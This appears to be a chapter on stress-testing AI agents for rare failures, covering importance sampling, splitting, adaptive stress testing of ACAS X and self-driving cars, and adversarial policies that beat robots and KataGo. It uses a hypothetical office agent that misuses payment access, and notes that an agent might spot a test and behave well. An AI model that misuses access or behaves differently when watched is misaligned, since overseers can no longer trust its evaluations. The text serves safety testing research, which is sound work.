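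Suppose a robot falls if a push exceeds 4.75 on a scale where natural pushes follow a standard normal distribution. About one push in a million is that strong. The top tenth of natural pushes exceed 1.3 and average 1.8, so the next proposal is a bell curve of the same width centered at 1.8. Its top tenth exceed 3.0, and refitting moves the center to 3.3. Another round moves it to 4.8. About half the pushes drawn from this last proposal knock the robot over, and 1,000 draws are enough to estimate the failure rate with a relative error of about 7%.

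The method can only find failures that its family of proposals can describe. If equally strong pushes from the other side also knocked the robot over, a narrow bell curve could cover only the pushes from one side. Corso and colleagues address this by combining several proposals.

*Multilevel splitting* leaves the natural probabilities alone and copies promising runs instead. The idea goes back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 on particle transmission. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, use a simple version to estimate how often a simulated wireless network fails to recover from a disruption. The same steps would work for a walking robot if the tester chose six levels of tilt, the last of which was a fall:

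1. Start 1,000 simulated walks. Suppose that 100 of them reach the first level of tilt. Save the full state of the simulator at the moment each one gets there.
2. Choose from these 100 saved states at random, with repeats, until there are 1,000 again. Continue each copy with fresh random disturbances.
3. Count how many copies reach the next level, save their states and copy them again. Repeat until some runs reach the last level.
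4. Multiply together the fractions that succeeded at each stage.

If a tenth of the runs succeed at every stage, the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million. This takes 6,000 partial runs, whereas 6,000 complete naive runs would have only about a 0.6% chance of including even one fall. López and Azarbahram give an approximate formula for the relative variance of the estimate, with M runs at each stage and success probabilities pₖ:

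Σ (1 − pₖ) / (pₖ M)

Here the squared relative error is 6 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 0.054, so the relative error is about 23%. Naive sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match it. The formula does not account for the similarity between copies of the same run, so the real error may be larger.

Splitting requires a simulator that the tester can stop, save and restart. If no run reaches the next level, the estimated probability of failure is zero, whether failure is impossible, there were too few runs, or the score led the search away from the failures.

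*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) was an early application of splitting to neural networks. The networks classified single inputs, so there were no runs to restart. Webb and colleagues instead made small random changes to the copied inputs and rejected any change that lowered the score below the current level. For image classifiers, the score measured how close the best wrong label came to beating the right one. Their estimates agreed with naive sampling wherever errors were common enough for naive sampling to work. They also checked 500 requirements on a small collision-prediction network, which could violate 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172, including eight for which ten billion naive samples found none.

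The cross-entropy method and splitting both need a score that rises before the failure. The score need not rise at every step, but runs with a high score must be more likely to fail later. The office agent has no obvious score like this. If the tester records only whether it misused payments, nearly every run scores zero, so the "top tenth" is arbitrary and there is no intermediate level at which to copy runs. Scoring how close the agent came to obtaining payment access would help the tester reach the dangerous situation, but it would not help with the decision itself if the agent behaves perfectly until it takes the money.

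### Learning from agents that fail more often

Uesato and colleagues faced the same problem because they recorded only whether each episode ended in failure. They tested two simulated agents. One drove a car around a race track and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body with 21 joints and failed if it fell. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid agent fell in only one episode in 110,000. Running it for another 300,000 episodes would yield about three falls, far too few to learn which starting positions are dangerous.

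Their method relies on a *failure predictor*, a neural network that estimates f(x) from the starting conditions (the shape of the track or the initial pose of the body). Running the predictor takes much less compute than running the agent. To search for a failure, the researchers draw 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from the natural distribution, test the agent on the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeat with a new set if the agent succeeds.

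Estimating the failure rate requires more care. They prove that the variance is smallest when the proposal is proportional to the square root of the failure probability times the original density:

Q(x) ∝ √f(x) × P(x)

The square root matters because the agent's behavior is partly random even after the starting conditions are known. For example, if two tasks are equally common, and the agent always fails one but fails the other only 1% of the time, naive sampling has a variance of 0.25 per test. Testing in proportion to f(x) × P(x), without the square root, would send only 1 test in 101 to the safer task. A failure there would have a weight of about 50, and the variance would still be 0.25. With the square root, 1 test in 11 goes to the safer task, and the variance falls to 0.047.

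To sample from this proposal, the researchers draw a starting condition from the natural distribution and accept it with probability √f(x). They repeat this until they accept one, then run the agent on it. Rejected conditions use almost no compute because the agent never runs on them. They can also replace the square root with another power of f. A higher power may work better if the predictor overestimates the risk, and a lower one if it underestimates the risk.

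The researchers train the predictor using a *continuation approach*, which learns where an agent fails from related agents that fail more often. Versions of the agent from earlier in training are convenient for this, because developers can save the results of training episodes without running extra ones. During training, agents may also act with added random noise to help them explore, which causes more failures. The predictor takes the stage of training, the amount of noise and the starting conditions as inputs. They discard the earliest episodes, in which the agent fails very often.

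A simplified model shows why this could work. Suppose the failure probability of an agent θ in starting condition x splits into two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g(x) measures how difficult the starting condition is, and h(θ) measures how prone the agent is to failure. An early humanoid agent might fall 20% of the time from an awkward pose and 1% of the time from an ordinary one, while the finished agent falls 0.02% and 0.001% of the time from the same poses. The awkward pose is 20 times as dangerous for both agents, but the early one falls 1,000 times as often, so it provides 1,000 times as many examples for learning g.

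The predictor may still estimate h badly for the finished agent, whose failures are rare, but this does no harm as long as the predictor learns the relative danger of different cases. Multiplying every prediction by the same constant does not change which pose ranks highest. It does not change the proposal either, because the probabilities in Q must add up to 1.

The method worked very well on both agents:

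| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, naive sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Experiments to estimate the failure rate, naive sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Experiments to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The episode counts are medians over five separately trained agents. For the failure rates, the researchers required 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true value. Finding a humanoid failure took 6 minutes of computing time instead of 77 hours. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the overall speedup was 61 times.

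The predictor reduced the work of estimating the humanoid's failure rate by a factor of 34, compared with 3,100 for finding one failure. To estimate the rate, the proposal must cover all the important regions where the agent fails, whereas one region is enough to find a failure. Uesato and colleagues argue that their proposal did cover them, because missing any would have made the estimates vary widely. They could check this only because they had measured the humanoid's true failure rate with 20 million naive episodes, and a tester who could run that many would not need importance sampling.

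They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at intervals during training. By the end of the evaluation, naive sampling had found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version that the failure predictor helped select was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using naive sampling. Taking the last version would not have been a good substitute, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

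### Do weaker agents fail in related ways?

Uesato and colleagues say their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the weaker agents, and this is its main limitation. Their test of a simpler method suggests that the failures may not always be similar. They reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, which usually found humanoid failures faster than naive sampling but found none for one of the five agents. That agent had learned to handle every case that had defeated its earlier versions, but it still fell from other poses.

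Later researchers have tested the condition on other agents. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, trained agents to park a car, walk as a humanoid and drive around a track, until each had succeeded in 100 training episodes in a row. They then trained failure predictors on the training logs. As well as ranking random cases in the way Uesato and colleagues did, they tried search algorithms that repeatedly altered a case to raise its predicted failure probability. These are the average numbers of failures per 100 tests:

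| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking random cases by predicted failure | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Best search algorithm, starting from training failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Both methods that used a predictor found significantly more failures than testing random cases did on all three agents, so the failures from training helped locate failures in the finished agent. On the humanoid, however, the ranking method's advantage was too small to show in these rounded averages, even though the humanoid's predictor was the most accurate of the three on held-out training episodes. A predictor's accuracy on training episodes therefore does not show how much it will help with the finished agent. Biagiola and Tonella also counted a humanoid or driving case as a failure only if the agent failed more than half of ten attempts, which excludes the low-probability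 failures that Uesato and colleagues wanted to measure.

In another experiment, they made training easier so that the finished agents would outgrow their early failures. Replaying those early failures found only one or two failures per 100 tests. A search using a predictor of success or failure found three for each agent. When the predictor instead learned a graded score, such as how far the car strayed from the center of the track, it could use near-misses as well as the scarce outright failures, and the search found 12 on the humanoid and 10 in driving. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid also had a natural graded score, the height of its head, but they reduced it to whether the humanoid had fallen.

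*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the overlap between old and new failures directly by running finished agents on cases from their training logs. In parking, 71 logged failures became passes and 20 passes became failures. On the humanoid, 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures. In driving, 227 failures became passes and 291 passes became failures. Going by the published failure rates, about 60% of the old parking and humanoid failures had disappeared, and nearly 40% of those in driving. Some of these changes are noise, because the same agent can pass a case once and fail it the next time, and the researchers ran each case only once.

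Predictors trained on the old results were still somewhat useful. The researchers measured how well each one ranked failures above passes, on a scale where a random ranking scores the failure rate. A simple classifier scored 6.1% on the finished parking agent, compared with 1.4% for a random ranking. It scored 14.9% against 6.6% on the humanoid, and 23.5% against 12.8% in driving. The researchers' own predictor, which learns to simulate whole episodes from the training log, did better on all three agents. Using a group of ten such predictors and the best search algorithm for each agent, they found between 12 and 22 new failures in 50 tests, compared with at most four from random testing.

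These experiments measured how many failures each method found, but a method can find many failures while missing most kinds of failure. In one driving search, Xu and colleagues' predictors found almost 37 failures in 50 tests, but 33 were exact repeats of logged cases, and nearly all the rest were of one type. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Biagiola and Tonella tested whether a proposal built from such a predictor would give the right failure rate.

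Reusing what was learned from a related system can also make a search worse. In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) trained adversaries to make a system fail, then reused what they had learned on other systems, including in a driving simulator. Adjusting an old adversary to a new system often gave a worse final result than starting from scratch. To fix this, they trained a new adversary alongside the old ones and learned how much to rely on each in each state.

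Training conditions can hide failures as well. *BlinkMimic* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid that learns to imitate recorded movements. During training it acts with added noise in randomized conditions, so some movements that fail in training are fine in deployment, and others fail only in deployment. The developers therefore also test the current policy regularly under deployment conditions. In an earlier version of the system, extra practice on the failures found this way reduced late failures from 55 to 14. In the final version, the numbers were too small to show a clear effect.

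All these agents fell, crashed or failed to park. Weaker versions of an agent usually have more of these capability failures, but they can have fewer failures from goal misgeneralization. An early version of the office agent might not know how to use payment access, so its log would contain no misuse for a predictor to learn from. The shield-collecting agent in Shah and colleagues' monster game reached the situation where its goal went wrong only because it had become good at destroying monsters. The CoinRun log wouldn't help a predictor either, because running right always led to the coin in training.

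A predictor trained on such a log could rate the dangerous case as safer than average, and sampling from the proposal would then test that case less often than naive sampling does. The humanoid predictor was partly protected against this because it gave higher failure probabilities to poses unlike those in its training data. But that helps only if the dangerous case also differs from the training data. The continuation approach can learn where a misgeneralizing agent would fail only if it has related agents that pursue the same wrong goal and reveal it more often.

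## Searching driving and aircraft simulators for failures

Engineers who test cars and aircraft usually have a written safety requirement, and they can measure how close each simulated run came to breaking it. This makes falsification practical, because they can search for failures of the finished system directly, often without using weaker agents.

### Turning a requirement into a score

Suppose a self-driving car must always stay more than 2 meters from the vehicle ahead. Engineers write such requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. If d is the distance in meters and the simulation lasts 30 seconds, the requirement is

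□[0,30] (d > 2)

The square means "always", and the brackets give the period in seconds. A diamond, ◇, would mean "at some point in this period".

The *robustness* of a run measures how far it was from violating the requirement. Here it is

robustness = (smallest value of d during the run) − 2

A positive value means that the car met the requirement, and a negative value means that it did not. In an invented search, the tester controls how a truck ahead of the car brakes:

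| Run | What the truck does | Smallest distance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brakes gently | 6.0 m | 4.0 |
| 2 | Brakes hard | 3.1 m | 1.1 |
| 3 | Brakes hard just after the car speeds up | 2.2 m | 0.2 |
| 4 | Does the same half a second later | 1.8 m | −0.2 |

The fourth run violates the requirement, so the search can stop. A tester who recorded only pass or fail would have seen three identical passes, with no sign that harder or later braking was worth trying.

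The same method gives a score for longer formulas. "Always" takes the lowest value over time and "at some point" takes the highest, while "and" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. For example, a *near mid-air collision* occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. If h and v are the two separations, the requirement to avoid this has a robustness of

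the lowest value over time of max(h − 500, v − 100)

This score can stay the same even as the aircraft move closer to a failure. When the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, the expression equals 2,500, and it still equals 2,500 if the vertical gap shrinks to 50 feet. In their survey, Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate robustness. Rescaling the quantities helps, but the tester may not know their ranges in advance.

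### Search algorithms and tools

Some search algorithms need only the score of each complete run. *Simulated annealing* randomly alters the disturbances, which are the parts of the environment that the tester controls, such as wind or other cars. It keeps any change that lowers the robustness. It also keeps some changes that raise it, with probability

exp(−β × increase in robustness)

where a larger β makes this rarer. With β = 2, the search would accept a step back from 1.1 to 1.5 about 45% of the time. These backward steps help it leave a dead end where every small change makes the run safer. Corso and colleagues also describe genetic algorithms, which recombine promising disturbance sequences, and Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of the score to choose the next run.

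The number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of a run, so other algorithms build the sequence step by step. *Rapidly exploring random trees* branch out from simulator states the search has already reached. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that chooses the next disturbance in each state.

The best-known tools are S-TaLiRo and Breach, open-source toolboxes that minimize robustness with algorithms such as simulated annealing. FalStar combines optimization with reinforcement learning, and falsify uses reinforcement learning alone. In the 2019 round of an annual competition, falsify did best, and on some problems it needed only one simulation after training.

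*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, which eight tools entered. One task is to find a starting position from which an F-16's automatic controller flies the plane into the ground within 15 seconds. A new entrant, CRLFal, uses reinforcement learning and rewards each step according to how much the system's latest behavior contributed to a violation. Its developers allowed it 100 simulations per search, while two of the other tools could use up to 1,500.

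Robustness isn't always a good guide. ATheNA, another entrant, combines it with a score that its developers write by hand after studying the system. One requirement says that a car that shifts into first gear must stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. For this requirement, ATheNA gave robustness no weight and used only the handwritten score, which favors a particular pattern of throttle and brake. It did the same for fourth gear, but not for second or third. Robustness was probably less useful here because a car is either in a gear or not, so there is little distance to measure.

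Testers can easily confirm a failure, and the competition's organizers check every input that a team submits. A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret. Testers can measure *coverage*, for example by the size of the largest region of disturbances that contains no test, but Corso and colleagues note that this is difficult to compute when there are many disturbances. Formal verification can prove that a system has no failures, but it requires a mathematical model of the system and is often impractical for large systems.

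### Looking for the most likely failure

A tester with enough control over the environment can almost always cause a crash, for instance by making an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment. Such a crash reveals little about the system. *Adaptive stress testing* therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the tester as a reinforcement learning agent whose actions are the disturbances. It receives

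- log p(x | s) at each step, where p(x | s) is the natural probability (or probability density) of disturbance x in state s
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most probable one earns the most reward. Suppose three moderately unusual disturbances, each with probability 0.3, cause a collision. Their logarithms add up to −3.6. A second collision requires two ordinary disturbances, each with probability 0.9, and one extreme disturbance with probability 0.001, and these logarithms add up to −7.1. The tester earns more reward for the first collision, which is 33 times as likely.

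Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system and gave them a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't see. Their tester didn't need access to that state because it controlled the simulation by choosing the seed for the random number generator at each step. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds up to that point. It explored further from the moments that had led to high rewards.

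The researchers found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. These numbers are not failure rates, because the encounters started in positions likely to lead to conflict and the algorithm tried 1,000 or 2,000 paths in each. When it found no near mid-air collision, the researchers could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Naive sampling with the same computing time found no near mid-air collisions.

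Most of the collisions involved several coincidences. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft. A more important failure involved three aircraft. Each received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three got the same vertical instruction, so they converged without separating in altitude. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

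The ranking of failures is accurate only if the probabilities used to compute it are accurate. In some of the collisions, one aircraft suddenly accelerated vertically toward another just as they were about to pass. Real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that makes this less likely, but the simulator did not include those alerts. Lee and colleagues therefore judged these collisions to be even rarer than their model predicted.

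### Cases where one system fails and another does not

ACAS X was designed to replace an older system, TCAS. On large sets of simulated encounters, it reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%. An average reduction can hide encounters in which ACAS X does worse, so Lee and colleagues searched for them with *differential stress testing*.

Two simulators ran side by side with the same random seeds, one using ACAS X and the other TCAS. The tester received the bonus if the ACAS X aircraft nearly collided and an equal penalty if the TCAS aircraft did. It also received more reward when the ACAS X aircraft passed close together while the TCAS aircraft stayed far apart and, as before, when the disturbances were more likely.

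The researchers searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained near mid-air collisions, and those 28 came from 10 starting positions. When the roles were reversed and the tester looked for failures of TCAS, it found 39 such paths from 22 starting positions.

In one encounter, TCAS gave no instruction and the aircraft passed safely. ACAS X instructed both pilots to level off, but they were climbing and descending too fast to do so before they crossed in altitude. It then strengthened its instructions in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back together. ACAS X also deliberately warns pilots later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alerts, and other encounters showed that this sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast.

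This method is the closest engineering counterpart to a search for divergence points. The baseline's success shows that the failure was avoidable, whereas an ordinary search may return a crash that no system could have prevented. A tester could apply the method to the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. The baseline could be an agent trained with the coin in random places, and the tester could search for levels where only the baseline gets the coin.

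A baseline that has the intended goal is hard to find. A developer who had an equally capable agent with that goal would use that agent instead, so the more realistic choices are a weaker agent or an earlier version of the agent being tested. An earlier version may have learned the same proxy, in which case both agents would fail together and the search would find nothing. The method also needs a definition of failure, which in the aircraft experiments was a fixed distance applied to both systems.

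### Estimating how often a car gets into danger

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) reject a strict requirement for self-driving cars because nobody can fully list the exceptions. For example, running a red light may be correct if the car is escaping an out-of-control truck behind it. They instead estimated how often a car gets into danger in ordinary traffic. They scored each run by its shortest *time-to-collision*, which is roughly how long the car has before it hits something if nobody changes speed or direction.

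The researchers simulated about 2 kilometers of Interstate 80 in California with six vehicles and tested one of them. The other five were driven by neural networks trained to imitate drivers in public traffic recordings. The researchers trained several of these networks and used the variation among them to generate a range of driving styles. They then used the cross-entropy method to find driving styles, starting positions and speeds that made dangerous situations more common, and used importance weights to correct the estimated probability of danger for this oversampling.

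For a driving policy that relied on lidar, a laser sensor, they obtained these results at the strictest danger threshold:

| Method | Simulations | Dangerous runs per million |
|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 |
| Naive sampling | 100,000 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |

The numbers after ± are standard errors. O'Kelly and colleagues report that, across their experiments, the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as naive sampling.

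The 100,000 simulations in the table do not include the search for the altered distribution, which took another 500,000 (100 rounds of 5,000). For a single estimate of this policy, naive sampling with all 600,000 simulations would have been more precise, with a standard error of about 4.6 per million, roughly half that of the cross-entropy estimate.

It did for a second policy, which drove using camera images. The search took only 20,000 simulations. Another 50,000 simulations gave an estimate of 59 ± 18 dangerous runs per million at the strictest threshold, compared with 113 ± 46 from 50,000 naive runs. At the loosest threshold, where dangerous runs were more common, naive sampling was slightly more precise.

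The altered traffic tended to box in the car under test, and vehicles behind it drove 20% faster. It also produced many sideswipes, partly because the researchers' score used time-to-collision measured from the center of the car, so a collision from the side counted as closer than one from the front or rear. Changing the measuring point would have changed which accidents the search favored.

### Training the tester only on critical moments

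Feng, Sun and colleagues obtained much larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained a neural network to control the surrounding traffic. Ordinary reinforcement learning works badly for this because crashes are rare and most maneuvers have no influence on them. After a crash, training reinforces every maneuver in the run, including those that made no difference. The effects of these irrelevant maneuvers cancel out over many runs, but they make each update very noisy.

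*Dense reinforcement learning* removes the moments when no maneuver by the surrounding cars would change the chance of a crash, and joins the remaining, critical moments together. Feng and colleagues prove that this leaves the average update unchanged. They also prove that its variance falls at least in proportion to the share of moments removed, if the size of an update does not depend on whether the moment is critical. They consider this assumption reasonable early in training.

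In the first experiment, the network controlled the eight cars nearest the one under test and earned a reward for making it crash. The method discarded 99.3% of the time steps and trained the network on the rest. This network learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical one trained on every step made no progress. In one crash, a car cut in and forced the tested car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car moved into its path. The 28 steps between these two maneuvers were unimportant, so training treated the maneuvers as consecutive.

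Estimating the crash rate required subtler control. Nearly all the traffic drove naturally, and the network set only the probability that one selected car would make a dangerous maneuver at a critical moment. Importance weights then corrected the estimate for the altered probability. Changing the probabilities at only a few steps helps keep the weights of long runs from becoming extreme.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the driving model under test crashed 0.158 times per million natural runs of 400 meters. Measuring this rate to within 30% with 90% confidence takes about 190 million natural runs, but the trained traffic cut this to an average of 91,000 runs. For 25-kilometer trips, the number of runs fell from 1.7 million to 1,800. The same traffic made testing a second driving model about a thousand times faster without being retrained.

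Feng and colleagues checked the method against 234 million natural runs. The estimates agreed on the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the difference in speed at impact.

In their experiments, training went wrong when the network learned only from runs that it generated itself. The reward penalizes crashes with large importance weights, because large weights make the estimate noisy. The network reduced the penalty by no longer producing those crashes, which made the estimated crash rate too low. They prevented this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that chose the dangerous maneuver 1% of the time.

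The method also depends on recognizing which moments are critical. Feng and colleagues used a model that estimates an upper limit on the chance of a crash within a short period, such as the next second. Their proof holds even if this model keeps some unimportant moments, as long as it doesn't discard any critical ones. Someone testing an office agent would need a similar model before training began, and to build it they would have to know roughly what the misconduct looks like.

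People can also identify dangerous moments. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) had people label states in simulated highway driving as dangerous or safe, and trained a classifier on the labels. They rewarded an adaptive stress tester for reaching states classified as dangerous. When the classifier's confidence was low, the reward depended more on the distance to the car ahead.

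They judged the resulting crashes by a separate set of driving-safety rules. In one of two starting situations, the median share of unsafe states in failed runs was 32%, compared with 21% for a search that used only the distance. This means the car drove dangerously for more of a typical failed run, not that the search found more failures.

Du and Driggs-Campbell also tried using the driving agent's own estimates of how much its choice of action mattered, but these helped only slightly. A car that is safely following another, with vehicles on both sides, has one good action and several terrible ones, so its choice matters a lot even though it is in no danger. The estimates are also low in the last moments before an unavoidable crash, when no action helps.

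### From the simulator to the road

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln sedan running open-source driving software, on two tracks in Michigan. The car drove among virtual vehicles whose movements the researchers synchronized with its own. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. They calculated that they would have needed 25 million and 21 million tests in natural traffic.

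These tests simplified real driving. Even the accelerated method would have required around 10,000 laps with the full traffic model, so the researchers used a simpler one. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio instead of detecting them with its own sensors, so the tests could not reveal a failure to detect another vehicle. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the shape of the road but left conditions such as the weather for later work.

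Their estimates are unbiased only for the crash rate in their simulation of natural traffic, which may differ from the real rate. The simulated highway result works out to about 0.6 crashes per million miles, compared with about 1.9 for average American drivers. This doesn't show that the driving model is safer than a person, because the first figure comes from a single simulated highway and the second from real roads of every kind.

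Real crashes are also too scarce to check thoroughly whether the simulation and the events generated in it are realistic. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) notes that critical events are rare and expensive to collect, which is why researchers generate them artificially. An inaccurate traffic model does less harm to a search for failures than to an estimate of their rate. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method can still find dangerous situations when the model is wrong, and engineers can then examine each one for realism.

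### Why vehicles are easier to test than office agents

Most of this success depends on having a requirement that a computer can check, such as whether two aircraft are within the specified distance. A rule like "Do not misuse the company's payments" is much harder to formalize, because the same transfer may be legitimate or fraudulent depending on who approved it and why. A tester could forbid all unapproved transfers, but the search would then miss any misuse that had the proper approval.

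A car also usually gets closer to another vehicle before hitting it, so the distance between them can guide the search. The office agent may take the money without warning, which would give a search as little guidance as knowing only whether a car is in first gear. The engineers who tested that car wrote a better score by hand, but they could first study a model of the gearbox, and nobody can yet read a language model's goals in the same way.

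Vehicle simulators model well-understood physics and a limited number of interacting parts, and engineers can run them millions of times. An office simulator would have to generate believable emails, documents and colleagues, and keep them consistent over a long task. It would also have to assign each a probability so that adaptive stress testing could favor the likely ones.

The probabilities also matter because a language-model agent might notice that a scenario is strange, conclude that it is a test and behave well. A search that makes the situation more and more tempting could then make the failure less likely to appear. ACAS X, by contrast, takes in distances, bearings and altitudes, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it responds differently when a simulator supplies them. The tester can therefore make an encounter as strange as it likes without changing how the system works.

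## Training an opponent to find an agent's weak spots

Many agents share their environment with others, such as rival players, other drivers or people who send them email. A tester can use reinforcement learning to train an opponent that takes one of these roles and tries to make the agent fail. Researchers call the trained opponent an *adversarial policy*. Adaptive stress testing also uses reinforcement learning to search for failures, but here the adversary controls only its own moves, which must be legal, and it isn't penalized for moves a normal opponent would never make.

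### Freezing the victim

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out the method for two-player games. They call the agent under test the *victim* and keep its policy fixed, as developers often do once they have validated a system. From the adversary's side, the victim is then just part of the environment. If T(s, a, v) gives the probabilities of the next state when the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action v, the adversary faces

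T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from the victim's policy in state s

Training the adversary is an ordinary single-agent problem, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it. The adversary earns a positive reward at the end of the game if it wins and a negative one if it loses or draws. It needs to observe the victim's actions, but it doesn't need to see inside the victim's network.

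The victims had learned through *self-play*, in which an agent trains against current and older copies of itself. The copies tend to play alike, so the agent gets little practice in states that neither side would enter. It can also keep making a mistake that its copies haven't learned to exploit. A random opponent enters unusual states, but it reaches the ones where the victim goes wrong only by chance. The adversary learns to steer toward those states because every win reinforces the moves that led to it, even if they would fail against other opponents.

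### Winning by lying on the ground

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had trained for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It fell into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner then fell over without being touched.

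To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner to its opponent by fixing the opponent's observed position at a typical starting value. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of the time, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it.

Unusual behavior alone wasn't enough to beat most victims. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in the blocking game and in sumo wrestling, though they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout. In sumo, where falling over means losing, the trained adversary knelt in the center of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than normal opponents.

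Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. This adversary won at least as often as the first one had, but it used a different trick, lying where the runner would trip over it.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

These robots were not especially capable, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations. The number of *visits*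 measures how much it searches before each move.

The researchers trained their adversary in three main ways:

- In *victim-play*, the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, because it is supposed to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
- The adversary also searches ahead, but an ordinary search would assume that KataGo plays like the adversary. *Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search* instead asks KataGo's network for its move whenever it is KataGo's turn. The version used for most of the training ignores KataGo's own search, since simulating that as well would multiply the cost by KataGo's number of visits.
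- A *curriculum* starts with an early version of KataGo, because a new adversary would lose almost every game against the final one. When the adversary wins often enough, it moves on to a later version, and eventually to versions that search more.

Like the continuation approach, the curriculum uses weaker agents to learn about a stronger one, but the weak spots changed between versions of the agent. An adversary that beat an early version did not work well against later ones, and the adversary that beat the final version did poorly against the early version.

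The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left stones scattered in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed without removing them, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. The adversary trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, and this *pass attack* won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

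They repeated the training against this protected version and got a very different attack. The new adversary lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't recognize that the ring is in danger until it is too late to save it. Training this *cyclic attack* took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attack won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without search. Against the ordinary KataGo, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting at which KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

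Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they had not simply become better at Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the cyclic attack from the game records and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 观察者网. Commentators had expected him to lose.

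### Three defenses and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained the rings. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But after more training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

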